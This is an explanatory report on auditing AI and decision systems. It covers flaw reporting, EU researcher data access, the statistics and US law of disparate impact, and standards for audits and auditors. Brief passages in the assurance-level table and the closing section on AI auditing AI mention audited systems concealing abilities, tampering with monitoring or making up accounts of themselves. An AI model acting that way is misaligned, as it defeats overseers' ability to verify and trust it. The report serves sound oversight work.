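Smaller companies tend to offer less. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64 per cent had a channel for reporting flaws, but only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

An auditor who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell, because a trick that works on one chatbot often works on others, and a fault in a model also affects every product built on it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors for a standard report and a coordination centre to pass it on. In the report, the auditor would state which system they tested, how to reproduce the flaw, which policy it violates and, for bad outputs, how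 often they appear.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a version of this after comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Reporters had to fill in several forms to warn several developers, and there was little sign that developers shared reports with competitors.

People reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first answer whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system directs people with such material to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Everyone else has to fill in only six fields. The system can send the finished report to many developers, databases and security agencies at once, and it doesn't store the report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design,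 and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting to the system.

This should save time, but Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them faster. The form also gives no legal protection, so a company could still suspend the person who sent it.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce tells the developer about security flaws before it tells the public. The policy treats these separately from behavioural flaws, such as conduct that makes a model less trustworthy.

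### The European right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers demand data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those used each month by at least 10 per cent of the EU's population. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that the research must concern systemic risks in the EU or what companies do about them. Such risks include illegal content, discrimination and harm to elections or children. This access is separate from the yearly audits that the companies commission, which *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes.

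There are two routes:

| | Public data | Internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers at universities, non-profits and similar bodies | Researchers at recognised research organisations |
| Who decides | The platform, subject to enforcement | The regulator in the country where the platform is based |
| What they can get | Posts and other material that is already public | Non-public data relevant to the risk |

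Under both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data safe and show that they need it. Those who want internal data must also promise to publish their results free of charge. Ireland's regulator handles many of these applications because Meta, Google, TikTok and other large platforms have their European headquarters there.

Once the regulator has approved a request for internal data, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can ask only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides whether to accept the alternative. This is a big advantage over the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the company makes that decision.

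But the Act doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by offering anonymised totals and ready-made data sets. An auditor who wants to know why Instagram promoted a particular post would need much more specific data.

#### Enforcement and results

The European Commission has mainly enforced researchers' access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, partly because X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public data and its application process needlessly obstructed them. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made access too burdensome. TikTok replied that loosening its safeguards could conflict with EU privacy law, much as Facebook had argued against AlgorithmWatch.

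The route to internal data opened only on 29 October 2025, so it has had little time to produce findings. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS described Article 40 as helpful but imperfect in a September talk, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

The most important change for AI auditors may be the designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission classed it as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI systems. A company's duties normally begin four months after designation, so hardly anyone can have used Article 40 on ChatGPT yet. It is also unclear how far the Article 40 right extends beyond search to the model itself, for example to OpenAI's safety tests.

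The Act does not cover most decision systems. LinkedIn is on the list, so a researcher could ask for data on how it shows jobs to men and women. The vendor of the interview program has far too few users to qualify, so an auditor who wanted its records would still need the vendor's permission, a regulator's help or a lawsuit.

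## How an audit measures disparate impact on marginalised groups

Disparate impact is a markedly worse outcome for one group under a rule or system that doesn't mention the group. The interview program, for example, might advance far fewer applicants of one race than of another even if it never receives an applicant's race.

Suppose that in one year the program advances 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 44 of 200 from group B. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision, which is 30% for A and 22% for B. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so B's is 22/30, or about 0.73.

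selection rate for A = 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30 per cent

selection rate for B = 44 ÷ 200 = 22 per cent

impact ratio for B = 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73

US federal guidelines on hiring, adopted in 1978, include a rule of thumb for such figures called the four-fifths rule. Agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The program's ratio of 0.73 is below that threshold. But the rule is only a screening device. Agencies may also act on smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant, and may disregard larger ones that rest on very few people.

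The calculation is simple, but the auditor must first make several choices, any of which can move the ratio across the 0.8 threshold.

### Which decision and which outcome

Hiring usually has several steps, and an auditor should measure the one the system controls. Even if the supermarket's managers later hired enough people from group B to balance the final figures, the applicants the program screened out would still have lost their chance. The Supreme Court ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a discriminatory test at an earlier step.

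The auditor also has to decide who counts as an applicant. Suppose 250 people from group B started the interview, but 50 gave up because the program didn't work with their screen readers. If the auditor counts everyone who started, group B's selection rate is 44 out of 250, or 17.6 per cent. Assuming everyone in group A finished, the impact ratio falls from 0.73 to 0.59.

The choice of outcome can matter even more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care without using race, and the hospital in the study automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent.

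The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The researchers then compared patients' health, using diagnoses and results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. A low predicted cost could therefore mean that a patient was healthy or had trouble getting care. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

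The researchers also trained new versions of the model on the same data. When the model predicted total cost, 14 per cent of the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 27 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This is strong evidence that the choice of what to predict caused much of the disparity, though the detailed records came from a single hospital.

Auditors of hiring software can copy this design. If the vendor trained the program to predict managers' ratings, an audit that also uses managers' ratings could miss the managers' prejudice. Employees' sales figures or error rates would be a better check, provided managers don't decide who gets the easy shifts.

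### Which groups

Whoever chooses an audit's question usually also chooses which groups it compares. Separate figures for race and sex can hide harm to people who belong to two groups, such as Black women. In 1976, a federal court in Missouri refused to let five Black women sue General Motors specifically as Black women. The court noted that the company had hired women for years, but those women were white.

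*Gender Shades* is still a good model for measuring disparate impact on an intersectional group. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined how well commercial software guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections had few darker-skinned women, who made up only 4.4 per cent of the people in one collection released by NIST.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own dataset of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist confirmed each person's skin type on a six-point scale. About 270 were darker-skinned women. The table gives the error rates.

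| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would have learned little about the other two. The balanced sample also made the second column fairly precise. It included 270 darker-skinned women, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for IBM's error rate on them is about 29 to 40 per cent. If they had made up 4.4 per cent of the sample, there would have been only 56 of them, and the interval would have widened to about 22 to 47 per cent.

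A balanced sample works well for comparing error rates between groups, but it distorts the overall error rate because real users don't come in equal proportions. To estimate the overall rate, an auditor has to weight each group by its share of actual users. *Gender Shades* also used only two gender categories and posed official portraits, so it can't show how the products treated non-binary people or handled poor lighting.

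### Missing group data

The vendor may not know applicants' race, sex or disability status. An auditor can ask applicants directly, ideally after the decision and through someone who keeps the answers from the employer. But some people will decline, and those who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

Auditors can also infer race from names and addresses. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames with data on neighbourhoods:

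P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 40 per cent are white, and that a white American is four times as likely as a Black American to live in a given neighbourhood. The weights are 0.6 × 1 for Black and 0.4 × 4 for white, so someone with this surname who lives there has a 27 per cent chance of being Black. An auditor who assigns each person to the most likely group will therefore label every Black person with that surname in that neighbourhood as white.

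Even random errors in assigning applicants to groups can hide a disparity. Suppose the method mislabels 50 of the 200 applicants in group B as group A, and 50 from group A as group B, and the mislabelled applicants advance at the usual rates for their true groups. The apparent selection rates become 24 per cent for group B and 29.6 per cent for group A. The impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.81, so the program passes the four-fifths rule.

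In practice, the errors are rarely random. The method tends to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and they may have higher incomes and different chances of selection than those it labels correctly. If the 50 missing applicants from group B had done unusually well, the program would look worse than it is. Using each person's probabilities instead of a single label keeps more of the information but doesn't remove this problem. An auditor can measure the errors by asking a random sample of applicants for their race and comparing the answers with the method's guesses. There is no comparable method for disability, since an auditor can't infer much from a surname or address about whether someone has a stammer.

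Official data in the US are also shrinking. Since 1966, large private employers have had to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending these reports. It voted 2–1 to end them on 8 December, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

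The reports covered employees rather than applicants, so they could not have shown whether the interview program was fair. The agency mainly used them to find employers to investigate. Karla Gilbride, the agency's former general counsel, told NPR that enforcement would become slower and less efficient without them. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the agency, says it can still subpoena the data during an investigation.

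Another proposal matters more to auditors of hiring tools. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency also plans to stop requiring employers to keep records that allow analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. If employers stop keeping these records, auditors will often have to infer race or collect the data again.

### Selection rates and error rates

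An impact ratio can look better or worse depending on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a fraud filter approves 99 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another. The ratio of approvals is 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the filter rejects 1 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, a tenfold difference. An audit of a system that rarely rejects anyone should report both the approval and rejection ratios.

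Selection rates also don't show whether the decisions were right. An auditor checks this by comparing error rates. In hiring, the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the program advances, and the false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom it rejects. An auditor who has outcomes only for the people hired can't calculate either rate. One solution is for the employer to advance a small random sample of applicants regardless of score and see how they do.

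Even when auditors have complete outcome data, they can disagree about which errors to compare. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score sold by Northpointe that ProPublica examined in 2016. In ProPublica's figures below, "flagged" means the defendant received a medium or high score, and a false positive is a flagged defendant who was not charged with a new offence within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
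|---|---|---|
| Charged with a new offence within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who had a new charge | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both did the arithmetic correctly but used different measures. ProPublica emphasised the false positive rate, which was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Northpointe replied that flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at roughly the same rate.

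When an outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect tool can't give both groups the same precision, false negative rate and false positive rate. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) explained why in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 people, with 500 future offenders in the first and 400 in the second. If the tool catches 60 per cent of the offenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group offend, it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 non-offenders in the first group (40 per cent) and 160 of the 600 in the second (27 per cent).

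- In the first group, the tool catches 300 offenders. For these to be 60 per cent of the people flagged, it must flag 500, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who don't offend. The false positive rate is 40 per cent.
- In the second group, it catches 240 offenders and must flag 400 people. It wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who don't offend, a rate of 27 per cent.

In general, if *p* is the share of the group that offends, PPV is the share of flagged people who offend, and FPR and FNR are the two error rates:

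FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If the base rate (the share of people who have the outcome being predicted) differs between two groups, a tool with the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both must have different false positive rates. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives.

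The formula doesn't determine which measure matters most. A defendant who would never reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, because it is their risk of being wrongly flagged. A judge with a flagged defendant in court may care more about how likely flagged defendants are to reoffend.

The outcome data are also open to challenge because they record new charges rather than new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent reflects policing, and Northpointe's claim that a score means the same thing for both groups has the same flaw. An auditor should therefore explain beforehand which error is worse and for whom, and still publish the other error rates.

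### Testing for chance

Some differences between groups arise by luck. A two-proportion test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would usually produce if both groups really had the same selection rate. In the main example, 344 of all 1,200 applicants advanced, or 28.7 per cent, so:

z = (0.30 − 0.22) ÷ √[0.287 × 0.713 × (1/1,000 + 1/200)] ≈ 2.3

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 2 times in 100. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96, which chance would produce about 5 times in 100, counting gaps in both directions. American courts have often looked for a gap of two or three standard deviations, which is a similar test.

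A statistically significant gap isn't necessarily important, because a significance test measures how easily chance could explain the gap, not how large it is. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 30 and 29.4 per cent would give a *z* of about 2.9, although the impact ratio, which measures the gap's size, would be 0.98.

#### Why the worst-treated group can be the hardest to prove harm for

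Suppose that 40 of the 200 applicants in group B are women and that 7 of them advance, a selection rate of 17.5 per cent. Their impact ratio compared with group A as a whole is 0.58, much worse than the 0.73 for group B. But *z* is only about 1.7, so the result isn't statistically significant. An auditor who reported only significant results would report harm to group B but not to the women in it, even though their selection rate was the lowest.

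This happens because a few decisions can change a small group's rate a lot. If three more of the women had advanced, their rate would have been 25 per cent and their impact ratio 0.83. The test is also likely to miss real harm. If the program's long-run selection rate for these women were 17.5 per cent, a test on 40 of them would fail to reach significance about six times in ten.

Confidence intervals describe the position better:

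| Group | Impact ratio | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Group B | 0.73 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| Women in group B | 0.58 | 0.30 to 1.15 |

The data are consistent with the women facing no disadvantage, but also with their selection rate being less than a third of group A's. Summarising this as "no significant disparity" would be misleading. It would be more accurate to report that the women's selection rate was much lower, but that the audit was too small to rule out chance.

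There are several ways to get a clearer answer:

- Collect more data. With about 100 women instead of 40, the audit would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap this large.
- Pool several periods. Four similar years would give 160 women, and at the same rates *z* would double to 3.4. This works only if the vendor hasn't changed the program much in the meantime. Pooling several employers can help too, but they may use different pass marks.
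- Sample deliberately. The auditor can submit extra test recordings by women from group B, much as *Gender Shades* sought out darker-skinned women's faces. The results would describe the program's behaviour on those recordings, not the employer's actual selection rate.
- Use a statistical model that combines the women's own results with those of group B and of women in general. This gives steadier estimates, but it can hide a problem that affects only women in group B.

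Testing many small groups raises the risk of finding a disparity where none exists. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent significance level and no group faces a real disparity, the chance that at least one result will look significant is still 64 per cent. To limit this risk, the auditor can name the most important groups in advance and treat other findings as leads to check in new data.

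The federal guidelines do not require separate figures for groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the labour force or workforce. This spares employers some calculations on samples too small to be meaningful, but it can leave out groups such as Native American applicants, who may fall below the limit in many places. A regulator could pool records from many employers to study groups too small to assess at any one of them.

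### Looking for the cause

An audit can measure a disparity without identifying its cause. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women who applied for graduate study. Researchers found that women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes. Within departments, they found no general bias against women and, if anything, a slight bias in their favour. An auditor of the interview program should therefore compare applicants for the same job.

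But such adjustments can hide a real problem. If the program marks down foreign accents and the auditor compares only applicants with the same "communication score", the gap may vanish because that score already contains the bias. The auditor should adjust for factors the system didn't influence, and report results with and without the adjustment.

Matched tests, such as submitting the same interview answers in two accents, can isolate one possible cause of a disparity. Economists have long run such tests on human recruiters. In a study of employers in Boston and Chicago, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent out nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. Those with typically white names got replies 9.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.5 per cent for those with typically Black names.

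#### Language models in hiring

Researchers now run the same test on language models. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models generally gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. An audit that averaged over race could have reported that the models favoured women and missed the lower scores for Black men.

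A gap of 3 percentage points between two groups matters more when the employer is more selective. If it advances 50 per cent of one group and 47 per cent of the other, the impact ratio is 0.94. If it advances 10 per cent and 7 per cent, the ratio is 0.70.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a different pattern when they tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. Telling a model not to discriminate, which earlier studies had suggested was enough, stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

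The two studies used different prompts, tasks and versions of the models, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Together, they make it hard to believe any general claim that language models are biased for or against a particular group in hiring. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and an employer would need a test of its own model with its own instructions.

Name tests also measure only part of disparate impact. A model could treat every name alike and still mark down résumés with employment gaps, which would disadvantage women who had taken time off to raise children. Both résumés in a matched pair have the same gap, so the test can't detect this. To measure it, the auditor would also need results from real applicants, or pairs of résumés that differ only in the gap.

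### US law in 2026

Federal law still prohibits unjustified disparate impact in employment, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing this prohibition and is trying to narrow it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma or a test score for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance, and the requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

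A case that goes to trial has three steps:

1. The applicant has to show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

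An impact ratio of 0.73 doesn't by itself prove that the interview program is illegal, but it helps with the first step, particularly if the auditor measured the program separately from the rest of the hiring process. Evidence that the scores predict job performance would help the employer with the second step. For the third, an auditor could ask the vendor to train several versions of the program and check whether any is just as accurate with a smaller gap.

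The employer can't raise group B's scores, because the 1991 law bans adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. A safer repair would change the program for everyone, for example by removing a measure of pronunciation that has nothing to do with the job.

#### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases a lower priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission later gave up such cases too, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went furthest. On 9 June 2026, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), it told the EEOC that the agency's hiring guidelines were unconstitutional and that the law should cover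 only practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

The opinion would make cases much harder for applicants to win. Employers would only have to show that a practice was a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and tests would count as job-related unless they had no plausible connection to the job. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap, and produce evidence of an equally effective alternative. On this reading, the supermarket could probably defend a program that scored "communication skills" without a study showing that the scores predicted anything.

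But the opinion doesn't change the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes the opinion as binding only on the EEOC. The National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the existing law, and that more states and cities are requiring bias audits or applying their own disparate impact rules. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination, which a separate federal law covers.

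The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules. After the rescission, the four-fifths calculation would still be useful as arithmetic, and courts could still find the guidelines' methods persuasive.

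#### Arguments for and against the retreat

The main argument for the retreat is that fear of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. It also argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so employers are always exposed. The guidelines add to the burden by listing 34 essential items of documentation for one kind of study linking a test to job performance. Lucas makes a related argument that companies used data such as the yearly workforce reports to favour women and minorities.

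The concern about pressure has some merit, because an employer that looks only at its impact ratio could be tempted to manipulate the result instead of fixing the test. But the law already penalised that kind of overreaction. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court ruled against the city for discarding test results without strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the case still shows what the incentives are.

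*Griggs* itself is the first argument against the retreat. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, and the Supreme Court held that good intentions didn't excuse the practice. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race. That is a fair point about the company's history, but the Court's reasoning didn't depend on it, and Congress later added disparate impact to the statute without requiring proof of intent.

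An intent test also works poorly for software. A vendor can train a program on past hiring decisions without mentioning race and still produce a disparity that nobody wanted or noticed. Comparing outcomes can reveal this harm, but asking what the vendor intended may reveal very little. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic commissioner, said of the workforce reports: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove."

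Employers could also lose from the retreat. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former leaders of the agency called the opinion a risk to employers. Without the guidelines, an employer can still face a lawsuit but no longer has an officially accepted method for defending its test. The National Law Review advises employers to keep analysing their data, under lawyers' supervision so that the results stay confidential. That may protect them in court, but it would also keep the results from outside auditors.

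The courts may settle part of the dispute. On 19 October the Supreme Court (2026) agreed to hear a case about school admissions in Montgomery County, Maryland. The question is whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show that their group did worse than its share of applicants would predict. Suppose a group makes up 40 per cent of applicants, and a new policy cuts its share of places from 60 to 45 per cent. Whether that counts as a disparate impact depends on whether the baseline is the group's previous share of places or its share of applicants. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the decision could also affect employment law.

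## Standards for audits and qualifications for auditors

A standard can specify what an audited system must satisfy, how the auditor does the work, or who may do it. For the interview program, a standard might require every group's impact ratio to reach 0.8, the auditor to test 300 recordings of people who stammer, or the auditor to hold a licence. A licensed auditor could still run a poor test, and a good test is hard to interpret without criteria for an acceptable result. When a company advertises that it "meets the standard", readers need to know which kind of standard it means.

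### Certified management systems

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, comes from two international standards bodies and sets requirements for organisations rather than AI systems. It covers an organisation's "management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes it uses to run its AI work. A certifier might check that the interview vendor has put someone in charge of risk, assesses new versions before release and records its decisions.

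A vendor could do all this and still sell an unfair program. Its staff might test for accent bias, find some, judge it acceptable under the company's own policy and file the paperwork correctly. ISO/IEC (2025) treats certification of AI products as a separate scheme under another standard, although a product certifier can reuse the management certificate to avoid repeating checks.

Checking the process is still worthwhile because a fairness test covers only the version tested, while good processes make the vendor more likely to notice when an update causes a fault. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine both processes and results, since either alone gives an incomplete picture. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They assume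 that better processes lead to better systems, which is plausible, but say that proving it would take long studies across many fields.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025 and mainly concerns who may issue these certificates. An accreditation body can use it to check a certifier, which in turn checks companies. It adds AI-specific rules to the general standard for certifiers of management systems, as ISO (2025) explains. In the final draft, ISO/IEC (2025) included these rules:

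- Certifiers can't advise their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also can't do a client's internal audits, even under another name.
- The certifier's staff must between them understand AI methods, the relevant law and the client's business. No single person has to know everything.
- Certifiers need insurance or similar cover in proportion to their clients' turnover.

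The published standard also partly governs how certifiers work, through rules on how long an audit should take. But none of this requires a certifier to test whether the interview program is fair.

### Standards for testing and reporting

Governments have started to agree on how evaluators should test advanced AI. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) provides guidance for third-party evaluators. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU. The UK's AI Security Institute, which belongs to the network, expects the guidance to make different evaluators' results easier to compare. But network members were still discussing basic questions, such as how flexible a template for evaluators' reports should be.

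Other standards cover how tests are reported. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for developers' reports on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The reports would explain what each evaluation tests, how the developer ran it and how the results affected the developer's decisions. This would make a weak test easier to spot, but a developer could report a weak test in full and still comply.

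### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants and other auditors often state how much confidence their conclusion deserves. When they give limited assurance, they typically report that they found nothing to suggest a claim was wrong. Reasonable assurance is stronger, though not a guarantee, and means they have gathered enough evidence to say that the claim is right in all important respects.

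Suppose the interview vendor claims that accents don't affect its scores. An auditor who read the vendor's test results and interviewed two engineers might give limited assurance. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably need to repeat the tests, add new ones and confirm that customers use the version tested. Both auditors might support the vendor's claim, but a buyer should rely much more on the second report.

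Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to frontier AI companies by proposing four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, chains of thought and some internal information | Standard tests found no sign of a dangerous ability | Abilities that are hard to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
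| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, safety cases, staff interviews | The company's tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
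| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The most important difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is that an AAL-1 auditor largely takes the company's word, while an AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and checks that the tested model is the one in use. AAL-4 is for people who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the US and China.

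Higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit of only the flagship chatbot could be accurate but miss a riskier internal tool with wider permissions. It could also find that the public product is secure even though the computers that store the model's weights are not.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable and AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year with some investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

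The autumn agreements don't match these levels exactly. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length and its use of staff interviews and private documents. But its main measurement used Anthropic's own scores, and it examined one question rather than the company's overall safety. Transluce's shorter pilot at OpenAI looks closer to AAL-1.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state the audit's level, what the audit left out and why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already can. An audit's conclusion should lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially. These rules would be useful even if nobody adopted the four levels.

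The levels are preliminary, as their designers acknowledge. Nobody has shown that an AAL-2 audit finds more faults than an AAL-1 audit, let alone enough to justify the extra cost. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in a model and its records, then giving audit teams different amounts of time and access to find them.

### AEF-1

AEF-1 is a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, it covers four main things:

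- An evaluator's payment can't depend on the results.
- Evaluators disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company.
- Evaluators choose their own methods, including what to measure and what counts as a failure, and don't just confirm tests the company picked.
- Readers can find out who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the company placed on access and publication.

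The AI Evaluator Forum points to three early adopters: Transluce, in an evaluation concerning mental health; METR, in its Frontier Risk Report; and SecureBio, in its published principles. All three are non-profits that already had reason to want such terms. It is less clear whether commercial firms such as Accenture will accept them, or whether companies will agree to them for their most sensitive work.

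A team could satisfy all of AEF-1's conditions and still choose a bad test, so meeting them doesn't establish that an evaluator is competent or that a model is safe.

### When one AI system audits another

Auditors increasingly use AI for part of their work, and an auditor with no ties to a company may still use the same AI model as the company. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) therefore proposes grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

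| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model family and version, tools and hosting | The audited system itself, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider that keeps the logs |
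| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | At most a shared cloud service | A provider that invents records before signing them |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware or cryptographic check behind the records |

An audit's overall grade is its lowest score. A regulator-appointed auditor who used the company's own model to read the system's account of itself would get 0, because the model could share the system's blind spots and the system could have made up the account. If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the middle score can't exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, has to sign the conclusion.

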